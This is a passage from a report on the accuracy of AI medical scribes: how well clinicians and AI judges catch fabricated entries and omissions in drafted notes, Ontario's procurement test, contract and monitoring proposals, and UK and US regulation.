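Biro and colleagues, who audited two commercial scribes, also tested reviewers in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, twenty primary care physicians checked AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the replies contained errors. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors and did about equally badly on omissions and false statements.

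Doctors may do better at reviewing visit notes than messages, because they have just seen the patient. But a note is usually longer, and a doctor may have a whole clinic's notes to sign at the end of the day.

Clinicians can miss omissions even when they have the source text at hand. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, asked three clinicians to compare AI summaries with the original text and highlight important content that was missing. Without software, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions that GPT-5 had identified and took 11.4 minutes per summary.

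Results are more encouraging for notes made by speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a language model's errors are harder to notice, because they usually fit the sentence and the patient, while a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence.

### Editing rates and review time

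Taylor reports that doctors at UC Davis changed a median of 9.0% of the words in a draft and left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) grouped 207 clinicians by how they edited. Four clinicians accepted drafts almost unchanged, 28 made very large changes, and the other 175 were in between.

*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* is more informative because it counts additions and deletions separately. In 248 notes, doctors added a median of 50 words and deleted a median of zero. At least half of the notes therefore had nothing deleted, so any fabricated entries in those drafts almost certainly stayed in. The word counts don't show how many fabricated entries the drafts contained, and there may have been few.

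Blease and colleagues report that of 141 British GPs who used scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their documentation. About 41% corrected nearly every draft, while 16% corrected 10% or fewer. Half considered the errors insignificant or minor, but they could only judge the ones they had noticed.

How much doctors edit a draft is a poor measure of how many errors they catch. Deleting "no leg swelling" changes three words, while rewording an accurate history can change a hundred. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which draws on 30,000 encounters, instead counts "atomic edits", the smallest changes made for a single reason. A hospital could sort its own edits this way and count how often doctors removed an unsupported statement.

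Clinicians seem to correct some overconfident drafts. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced draft text, they added hedging more often than they removed it. The edits can't show how many overconfident diagnoses clinicians left unchanged.

Careful checking also takes much longer than reading. The emergency department study estimated that reading all its drafts would take 3.1 hours, or about 45 seconds per note. In simulations cited in *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At these rates, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend 15 minutes reading the drafts or 90 minutes editing them.

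In the network of 14 emergency departments, 164 clinicians wrote some notes with AI and some without. Their median editing time was 19.2 minutes with AI and 18.4 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the study GAO cites, scribes saved about two minutes per appointment, so two extra minutes of checking would cancel the time saved. A hospital that buys a scribe to save time therefore has a reason not to ask for the careful review it relies on for safety.

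*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians in demanding specialties often either edit the draft heavily or use the AI scribe only for sections they consider reliable.

### Looking for false entries and missing facts

A doctor can catch false entries by asking what supports each statement in the draft. This check won't reveal omissions, which she can find only by starting with the visit and looking for each important fact in the draft.

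Suppose the draft for the cough visit says "no leg swelling" and leaves out the advice to return in two weeks. The doctor may think the finding sounds right for this patient, and to catch the error she has to ask herself whether she checked the patient's legs. Nothing in the draft prompts her to think about the missing advice, so she has to remember giving it and then look for it.

Reading the draft from top to bottom mainly helps a doctor catch false entries. To catch omissions too, she could write down the main points of the visit before opening the draft, so that it doesn't influence what she remembers.

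### Why AI judges overlook omissions

Hospitals and vendors can also have an AI judge compare the note with the transcript. Fox and colleagues tested such judges on 500 pairs of notes, each with an accurate note and a copy containing one planted error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202.

The researchers tried eight versions of a judge, which differed in whether the prompt covered missing information, whether the output was a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether the judge produced one answer or eight. They measured paired discrimination, how often a judge scored the flawed note below its accurate twin, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.50.

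The eight versions of the judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Omissions are harder to detect because the note contains no statement for the judge to compare with the transcript. Adding votes or changing the wording made little difference. Letting a judge reason at greater length helped it find omissions, but it still scored lower on them than on added or altered content.

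The results improved when the researchers replaced the open question "is anything missing?" with a list of specific facts to look for:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second model removes weak or repeated items and grades the importance of the rest.
3. The judge looks for each fact in the note and records whether it is there.
4. Software flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

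The researchers also tried a cheaper method, in which one long prompt tells a single model to list the facts and check them itself.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Open question, best yes-or-no version | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Open question, best scoring version | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate fact list, flag if a critical fact is absent | 24.6% | 2.7% |
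| One prompt that lists and checks the facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Most of the improvement came from requiring a separate answer for each fact. When the researchers gave a judge the list but asked for one overall score, they got only about a third of the gain. Averaging the answers wastes information, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. On a smaller set of notes, a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% of notes with an omission, while the rule in step 4 caught 20.6% from the same answers at the same false-alarm rate.

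The separate list costs about $0.45 per note and shows the doctor which fact is missing. The single prompt costs about $0.05 but returns only a score, so she would have to search the note for the omission herself.

Neither method is close to replacing a human reviewer. If 15 of every 100 notes have an omission, then at the rates in the table, the single prompt would flag about 11 notes, five or six of them correctly, and miss nine or ten of the 15. The separate list would flag about six notes, four of them correctly, and miss 11.

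These rates also depend on which notes are checked. On 261 notes from the three commercial scribes, the single prompt flagged 85.1% of those with a verified omission and 44.2% of those with no verified error. Some of the notes with no verified error probably did have omissions, since the census used a strict standard. With the cut-off reset for these notes, the prompt flagged 32.2% and 5.2%, respectively. A hospital would need to set the cut-off using its own notes.

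Both methods nearly always missed an omission when the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. The separate list caught none of 57 such cases, and the single prompt caught four. If a draft drops an allergy from the allergy section but mentions it in the plan, a judge will probably count it as present. A hurried reader may look only in the allergy section and miss it.

A list of transcript facts, like any measure of completeness, is a poor way to find fabricated entries. When scored by coverage of the list, the separate-list method reached only 0.66 on added or altered content. A hospital that uses this method therefore also needs to check the note's entries for supporting evidence in the transcript.

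The instructions for that check also matter. The judge that Fox and colleagues' company already uses accepts stock phrases such as "denies fevers, chills, weight changes" as normal if the doctor asked about general systems, so it could let through a specific denial that the patient never made.

### One broad question or several narrow ones

Gupta and colleagues at Suki tested how the scope of a question affects an AI judge. They moved sentences into the wrong section of 40 public reference notes, one at a time, then gave the judge the complaint "Content is in the wrong section of the note." It found all 126 misplaced sentences but also flagged 28 of the 40 unaltered notes (70%). It flagged 1.60 sentences per unaltered note and 1.68 per altered note, so a flag was weak evidence that a note had been altered.

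Some of these false alarms may have pointed to real faults, since the reference notes weren't perfect. But in about half, the judge applied a stricter standard than Suki's rules and flagged content they allow in the history, such as family history.

The researchers then split the complaint into narrower questions, such as whether a sentence in the history contains a plan or a definite diagnosis. These questions caught 109 of the 126 misplaced sentences, and each one flagged between 2% and 26% of the unaltered notes. Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, rose from 0.30 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

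Much of that gain came from more detailed prompts. When the narrow and broad questions had the same rules and worked examples, the narrow questions raised J by 0.19 to 0.26 on three models. When the researchers combined the narrow checks into a single alarm for the whole note, the broad question did better on all three. Narrow questions are therefore more useful for showing a doctor which sentence to check, while a broad question is more useful for choosing which notes need a second look.

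The team's judge, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, also found all 40 of the invented examination findings that had barely lowered the notes' ROUGE scores. When run on GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-Next, the judge found none with the narrow question about invented examinations. A vendor that changes a judge's model could disable a check without noticing, so it should repeat the planted-error test after every change.

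Planted errors are also easier to find than real ones. In real notes, only 24% of the misplacement judges' flags matched a clinician's complaint, and the judges found 13% of the problems clinicians complained about.

Even in real notes that clinicians rated 5 out of 5, the judges marked about 6% of sentences as unsupported and about 21% of facts from the visits as wrongly omitted. The judges raise false alarms, so the true rates may be lower.

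### Flags with a chosen miss rate

Bedi and colleagues' CARE system flags possible errors in a draft and lets a hospital choose how often it may miss one. A model rates each sentence five times, scoring it as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0), and the software averages the scores. It flags every sentence whose average is at or below a threshold, which it sets using documents whose errors are already labelled.

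Suppose the hospital will accept an unflagged hallucination in no more than 15% of documents and has 100 labelled examples. CARE picks the lowest threshold at which no more than 14 of the 100 contain an unflagged hallucination. The limit is 14 because the formula adds one to both the 14 and the 100 as a safety margin, and 15 out of 101 is just under 15%. The guarantee is an average over similar documents, so it may fail if the hospital changes its scribe or uses the scribe in a different specialty.

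On ACI-Bench, CARE flagged 3.7 sentences per note and caught 87.5% of the sentences GPT-5 labelled unsupported. It still missed at least one unsupported sentence in about 12% of notes. Only about 4.4% of all sentences were unsupported, so roughly three out of four flags must have been false alarms.

Two clinicians also labelled 46 documents, including radiology and hospital summaries. CARE flagged 73 of the 83 sentences they marked as hallucinated (88%). This probably overstates its performance on new documents, because most of the 46 came from the set used to choose the thresholds.

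The team then tested CARE in 75 reviews by three clinicians, with its flags shown in about half of the reviews. With the flags, clinicians found or were shown 79.0% of omissions, compared with 50.4% without them, and took no longer. But the 79.0% includes every omission that CARE displayed, even if the clinician ignored it. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only to 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance.

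The study's results were less encouraging for hallucinated sentences, which clinicians edited at similar rates whether or not CARE had flagged them. A hospital that adds warning colours to its drafts should therefore measure how many errors doctors correct, as well as how many the software finds.

VeriFact, which Bedi and colleagues cite, splits a document into individual facts and checks each against the patient's electronic record. Developers often report how closely such a tool agrees with clinicians, but overall agreement can be misleading when errors are rare. On the ACI-Bench notes above, a checker that approved every sentence would match 95.6% of the labels without catching any errors. In the CARE study, even the two clinicians agreed less on which sentences were hallucinated than on support overall. A buyer should ask what share of clinician-confirmed errors the tool found and how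 many of its flags were wrong.

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find omissions in AI summaries of hospital stays. One model, trained on 5,000 admissions, predicts which facts clinicians would include, and a second checks whether the summary contains them. Two clinicians reviewed the ten leading candidate omissions for each of 25 admissions, and at least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten. When a language model judged importance in place of the trained model, the average was 3.3. The method hasn't been tested on visit notes, and it may overlook facts that clinicians habitually leave out.

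### An order for checking the draft

A doctor with limited time should begin with the entries that could do the most harm or that only she can verify.

1. **Allergies and medicines.** Check every drug, dose and allergy, and look for any that are missing. This was the largest group of verified errors in Fox and colleagues' census.
2. **Examination.** Delete any finding that she didn't observe. If she examined the patient in silence, neither the transcript nor an AI judge can tell her whether the entry is right.
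3. **Diagnoses.** Delete any that she didn't make, and restore words such as "probable" where the draft has dropped them.
4. **Actions recorded as done.** Check that each test, treatment and piece of advice took place, and wasn't only planned or discussed.

She can then read the rest of the draft and compare it with the main points she jotted down. This order is a proposal based on where errors occur and the harm they could cause. None of these studies compared it with reading from top to bottom or tested whether jotting down the main points helps. Researchers have tested the fact lists and calibrated flags, but haven't shown that either leads to more accurate signed notes.

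Linking each sentence to its evidence could make all four checks faster. Clicking "no fever" would open the patient's answer in the transcript and the audio, and clicking a blood pressure would open the chart entry. In the cough visit, "Lungs clear" would have no link, so the software would prompt the doctor to confirm or delete it.

A link can also give false reassurance. In the thumb spica case, "thumb spica applied" could link to the moment when the clinician proposed the splint, a few words before dropping the idea. The link should therefore show the surrounding conversation and any later mention of the same subject. If the software displays a quotation, it can search the transcript for those exact words, which would catch an invented quotation without another AI judge. To catch omissions, the software needs to show important passages of the transcript that have no matching sentence in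 the draft.

These links are also a proposal, but a hospital could test them along with the review order by adapting Biro and colleagues' method. The hospital would plant fabricated entries and omissions in some drafts of mock visits, leave others unaltered, and randomly assign doctors to their usual review or the new one. The doctors should conduct the mock visits themselves so that they can draw on their memory of the examination. The hospital would count the errors each group caught, the correct statements it deleted and the time it took. If usual review catches 30% of the errors, the hospital would need at least 93 planted errors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 50%. It would need more if each doctor reviews several drafts, because the same doctor will tend to catch a similar share of the errors in each one.

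## Setting purchase terms, monitoring and official rules

Clinicians miss many errors in drafts, so a buyer needs to know a product's error rate before signing a contract. Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, ran a small test before it approved 20 AI scribes for clinicians to buy. Nine of the 20 produced fabricated content in that test, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026).

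### The Ontario test

Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated visits. The vendors ran the recordings through their own software and sent back the notes, with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health, two bodies that advised on the purchase, then judged whether each note was accurate and complete.

| Error | Approved products that made it, of 20 |
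|---|---|
| Invented content | 9 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Key details about the patient's mental health missing from at least one note | 17 |
| Such details missing from both notes | 6 |

The invented content included a referral for therapy, blood tests that nobody had mentioned and the examination finding "no masses found". A wrong drug is also a fabricated entry, because the recording contradicts it, so at least 12 of the 20 products produced a fabricated entry. Since every vendor had the same recordings, all 12 errors may have come from one difficult drug name.

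These figures are shares of products, and two visits are too few to estimate any one product's error rate. A product that fabricates something in one note out of five would still produce two clean notes 64% of the time, so the 11 products with no invented content may be no better than the other nine. The auditor also points out that nobody watched the vendors generate the notes. A vendor could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result, which would make its product look better than it is.

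The scoring gave the test very little influence over which products Supply Ontario approved.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average score of approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, including the choice of templates | 47 | 43 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| All criteria, including those not shown | 530 | 405 |

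Accuracy made up 4% of the total score, and format counted for more than twice as much. Vendors needed 371 points overall but no minimum accuracy score, so the average approved vendor would have passed even with a zero for accuracy. Before any scoring, vendors also had to declare that their products met certain requirements, including generating comprehensive notes.

Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future but refused to give accuracy more weight, arguing that the mandatory and scored criteria together already gave it enough. This defence is weak because vendors met the mandatory criteria by declaring that they did. *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026), written for Healthy Debate by doctors who use scribes, treats this reliance on vendors' unverified statements as a more important finding than the hallucinations.

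The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors arose during the province's review of the products and "not actually in operational use with doctors", according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. He is right that the auditor didn't examine notes from real visits. But Supply Ontario approved the products after seeing the errors, and the auditor describes no retest to show that the vendors had fixed them. The test took place before the purchasing arrangement began in April 2025, so the products may have improved since.

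The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, calls the inaccuracies a manageable risk as long as buyers are disciplined and clinicians review the notes. In Ontario, guidelines told doctors to review each note, but doctors didn't have to confirm that they had. The auditor recommended that vendors build in a mandatory confirmation, and Supply Ontario agreed to look into it. A confirmation button would record who accepted the note, but a hurried doctor could click it without reading the note.

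### What to put in the contract

| Subject | What the buyer could require |
|---|---|
| Error rates | Separate rates for fabricated entries and omissions, with the counts and the full audit instrument |
| Test before purchase | Recordings with known gaps, which the vendor hasn't heard, played through the live product by the buyer |
| Minimum standard | A pass mark for fabricated entries and another for omissions, which no other criterion can offset |
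| Retained evidence | The first draft, audio, transcript, template and software version, in a form the buyer can export |
| Changes | Advance notice of any change to the model, prompt or default template, with time to retest and a right to suspend use |
| Inference | A written statement of whether the product infers diagnoses or codes that nobody said aloud |
| Payment | A fee that doesn't depend on billing levels, diagnosis counts or extra revenue |

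With a single accuracy score, a product that leaves out half the visit but invents nothing could get the same 12 out of 20 as one that records everything but adds a false allergy.

Keeping recordings of medical visits is risky because they are sensitive. A hospital could keep all the audio for 60 days, draw its audit sample during that time and delete the rest. If it chose the sample in advance, clinicians might learn which visits it would check and review those drafts more carefully. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells buyers to ask how long the supplier keeps audio, transcripts and final outputs. Buyers should also ask how long the supplier keeps the first draft.

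The payment term matters because a vendor that takes a share of extra billing earns the same whether a practice fixes its records or adds false entries. With a 20% share, it would collect $3,000 from each practice in the earlier billing example. For the same reason, a hospital should not tie its own clinicians' bonuses to coding yield.

A provincial agency or a large health system can negotiate these terms, but a family doctor buying one subscription can't. The terms are a proposal based on how the errors arise, and no published study seems to have tested whether contracts that include them reduce fabricated entries.

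In *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital executives, NHS England says contracts should give the buyer rights to monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes in functionality, including when the supplier updates its AI model. The letter sets no error rates and leaves each organisation to decide what to measure.

### Monitoring after purchase

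A product that passed its test can get worse after an update or when a new department starts using it. In its guidance, NHS England tells organisations to audit notes continually and to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, and suggests comparing the supplier's reported figures with their own.

The simplest design is to review a random sample of the same size every month with the same audit instrument. Suppose a hospital checks 50 notes a month and normally finds a fabricated entry in about five of them, or 10%. It could investigate whenever the count reaches ten. If the true rate stayed at 10%, chance alone would trigger an investigation about once every 41 months. If the true rate doubled to 20%, the hospital would have a 56% chance of noticing in the first month and about a 91% chance within three. A smaller sample would be cheaper but could take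 much longer to reveal the same problem.

Results for each section of the note can help a hospital find what to fix. Suppose the 50 notes contain 10 fabricated entries one month and 17 the next, and the number in the examination section rises from one to nine. The total for the other sections has hardly changed, so the hospital should look first for an update or a new template that affects examinations.

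Estimating the rate for each specialty takes longer. If ten specialties share the 50 notes equally, each gets five a month, and five clean notes are compatible with a true rate as high as 45%. After a year each specialty has 60 notes, and if all 60 are clean, the upper limit falls to about 5%. A specialty that has just started using the scribe should have a larger sample for its first few months.

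Reviewers should check the signed note as well as the draft. If 50 drafts contain 20 fabricated entries and 15 remain after signing, the clinicians removed a quarter of them. The hospital can use that comparison to decide whether to press the vendor for better drafts, give clinicians more time to review, or both.

Every update needs a separate check. The hospital can run its stored test recordings through the new version and compare the results, gap by gap, with those from the old version. It should keep those recordings from the vendor, which could otherwise tune the product to them.

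Billing figures are more useful beside the error counts from the same months.

| Average billing level | Fabricated entries in signed assessments | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Steady | Have coders assign levels from a sample of recordings and charts, to see whether the extra billing reflects work done |
| Rises | Rise | Find the visits where an unsupported problem raised the level, and correct the notes and bills |
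| Steady | Rise | Treat it as a safety problem, because false entries can do harm without changing the bill |

For this comparison, the hospital should measure both fabricated entries per note and grounding, and take clinicians who don't use the scribe as a baseline for billing. Diagnoses still need clinical validation.

### When a scribe counts as a medical device in Britain

The Ontario auditor cited England as a model. In April 2025, NHS England had told its organisations to use only scribes registered with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class. Eleven weeks after the auditor's report was published, the MHRA decided that many scribes are not medical devices.

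The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on July 29, bases the decision on what the manufacturer intends the product to do.

| Product | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a visit for the clinician to review | No |
| Suggests codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
| Drafts a discharge letter from the visit and the patient's record | No |
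| Offers suggested diagnoses or treatments, even with a disclaimer | Yes |
| Only summarises, but its advertising says that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| Saves notes and orders tests without a clinician's review | Yes |

The guidance describes hallucination as a well-known hazard that manufacturers should reduce through design before relying on warnings. But it does not cover products outside the device rules, including ordinary scribes that only write summaries.

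An invented diagnosis doesn't change a product's status either, because the MHRA's position is that an unintended output doesn't in itself give a product a new purpose. If a scribe writes "peptic ulcer disease" when nobody named a diagnosis, the entry could still affect treatment just as a diagnostic device's output could. A vendor that advertised such inferences as a feature would probably be selling a device, which is one reason to get the vendor's answer in writing. A device that offers a direct diagnosis is in Class IIa and must be certified by an outside body.

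One part of the guidance could help reduce fabrication. A product can show reminders about potentially missing data without counting as a device, provided that it doesn't recommend anything new. A vendor could therefore probably have its scribe ask what the doctor heard in the patient's chest, instead of guessing, without taking on a device manufacturer's obligations.

The Royal College of Physicians objects that regulators could treat similar technologies differently because of how their makers market them. The MHRA's own examples support this objection, since two scribes with identical functions are classified differently if one has bolder advertising. Doctors and patient advocates quoted in BMJ Group's *AI scribes* complain that the ruling leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess.

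England also has a national registry of scribe suppliers, but it offers limited protection. A notice on Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement site, describes it as a platform where suppliers can "self-declare compliance" and submit evidence. NHS England says it makes only preliminary checks that submissions are complete and doesn't endorse any listed supplier. An English hospital that treats the registry as proof of accuracy would be making a mistake similar to Ontario's, where the first stage also relied on vendors' own declarations.

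These rules may change soon. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which advises the UK government, published its recommendations on September 10. The government accepted all 44 of them on October 6 (*Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026).

### Errors that patients found

Patients can catch some errors that clinicians miss. Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, commissioned a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026 and collected 44 accounts that people volunteered for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). One patient, who works in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in the summary. Staff eventually corrected it and called it a typo.

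In another case, a scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", which reversed its meaning, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. Demyelination is damage to the coating of nerves and a sign of multiple sclerosis. The article also reports that 27 scribes are in use in the English health service.

Forty-four volunteered stories can't establish an error rate, and Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make records more or less accurate than clinicians' own notes. One patient reported that a letter was more accurate than earlier ones. The poll is better evidence about opinion. It found that 69% of respondents would be more comfortable with scribes if the clinician clearly committed to checking the content, and 81% wanted the clinician to tell them about the scribe and ask for consent. Nearly 90%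 of those with an appointment in the past year were not aware of a scribe being used, though many of those appointments may not have involved one.

Healthwatch England wants regulators to set consistent standards for whether and how staff must check summaries, and to tell patients where to report a problem. A hospital could add those reports to its monitoring. It would still need the monthly sample, because patients can spot a wrong drug or an illness they never had but usually can't tell whether "lungs clear" is true.

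### The United States and the Pieces settlement

AI scribes in the United States are also largely outside device regulation. Gerke et al. (2025), in *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows With Artificial Intelligence*, write that current AI transcription tools aren't considered regulated devices under federal law. Unless that changes, responsibility for their safety falls on parties other than device regulators. Gerke et al. analyse how courts might hold clinicians, hospitals and manufacturers liable for harm. If a false entry ends up in a bill, it can also lead to a case under the False Claims Act.

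In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published joint guidance for hospitals on responsible AI use. *AI Governance in Health Care*, a page by the law firm Baker Donelson, treats human review as a baseline for AI that affects patients but warns that clinicians often fail to detect or correct the AI's errors.

State consumer law can apply to a vendor's accuracy claims. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised hospital patients' conditions and treatment for staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, and the state alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and could mislead hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years, it must either explain what any such figure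 it advertises means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor substantiate the figure.

A buyer could have questioned the figure with simple arithmetic, because even a vendor that found no severe errors would need to check about 300,000 items to support a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. The figure also excludes any fabrication that the vendor grades as minor. The settlement binds only Pieces, but any buyer can ask other vendors for the same disclosure.

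### Who is responsible for a false entry

None of these rules and documents appears to set a maximum rate of fabricated entries.

| Rule or guidance | Who is responsible | Does it address fabricated content directly? |
|---|---|---|
| MHRA, for scribes that aren't devices | Outside its scope, which leaves the clinician and the organisation | It names hallucination as a hazard, but the device rules don't apply |
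| MHRA, for scribes that are devices | The manufacturer, for meeting device law | Yes, it expects the design to reduce the risk |
| NHS England | The user, for checking and approving the output; the organisation may also be liable for claims | Only as part of output errors and inaccuracies in general |
| Ontario's purchasing arrangement | The doctor, who is meant to review the note | The test recorded hallucinations, but scoring had no minimum for accuracy |
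| US device law | Clinicians, hospitals and manufacturers, under general liability law | No |
| Pieces settlement | The vendor, for its advertised accuracy but not for individual entries | Yes, through disclosure of how it calculates a hallucination rate |

NHS England advises organisations to limit their own exposure through contracts that set out the supplier's role and liability. These terms are easier to enforce if the hospital keeps the software's first draft, which can show whether the software introduced a false entry or someone added it later.
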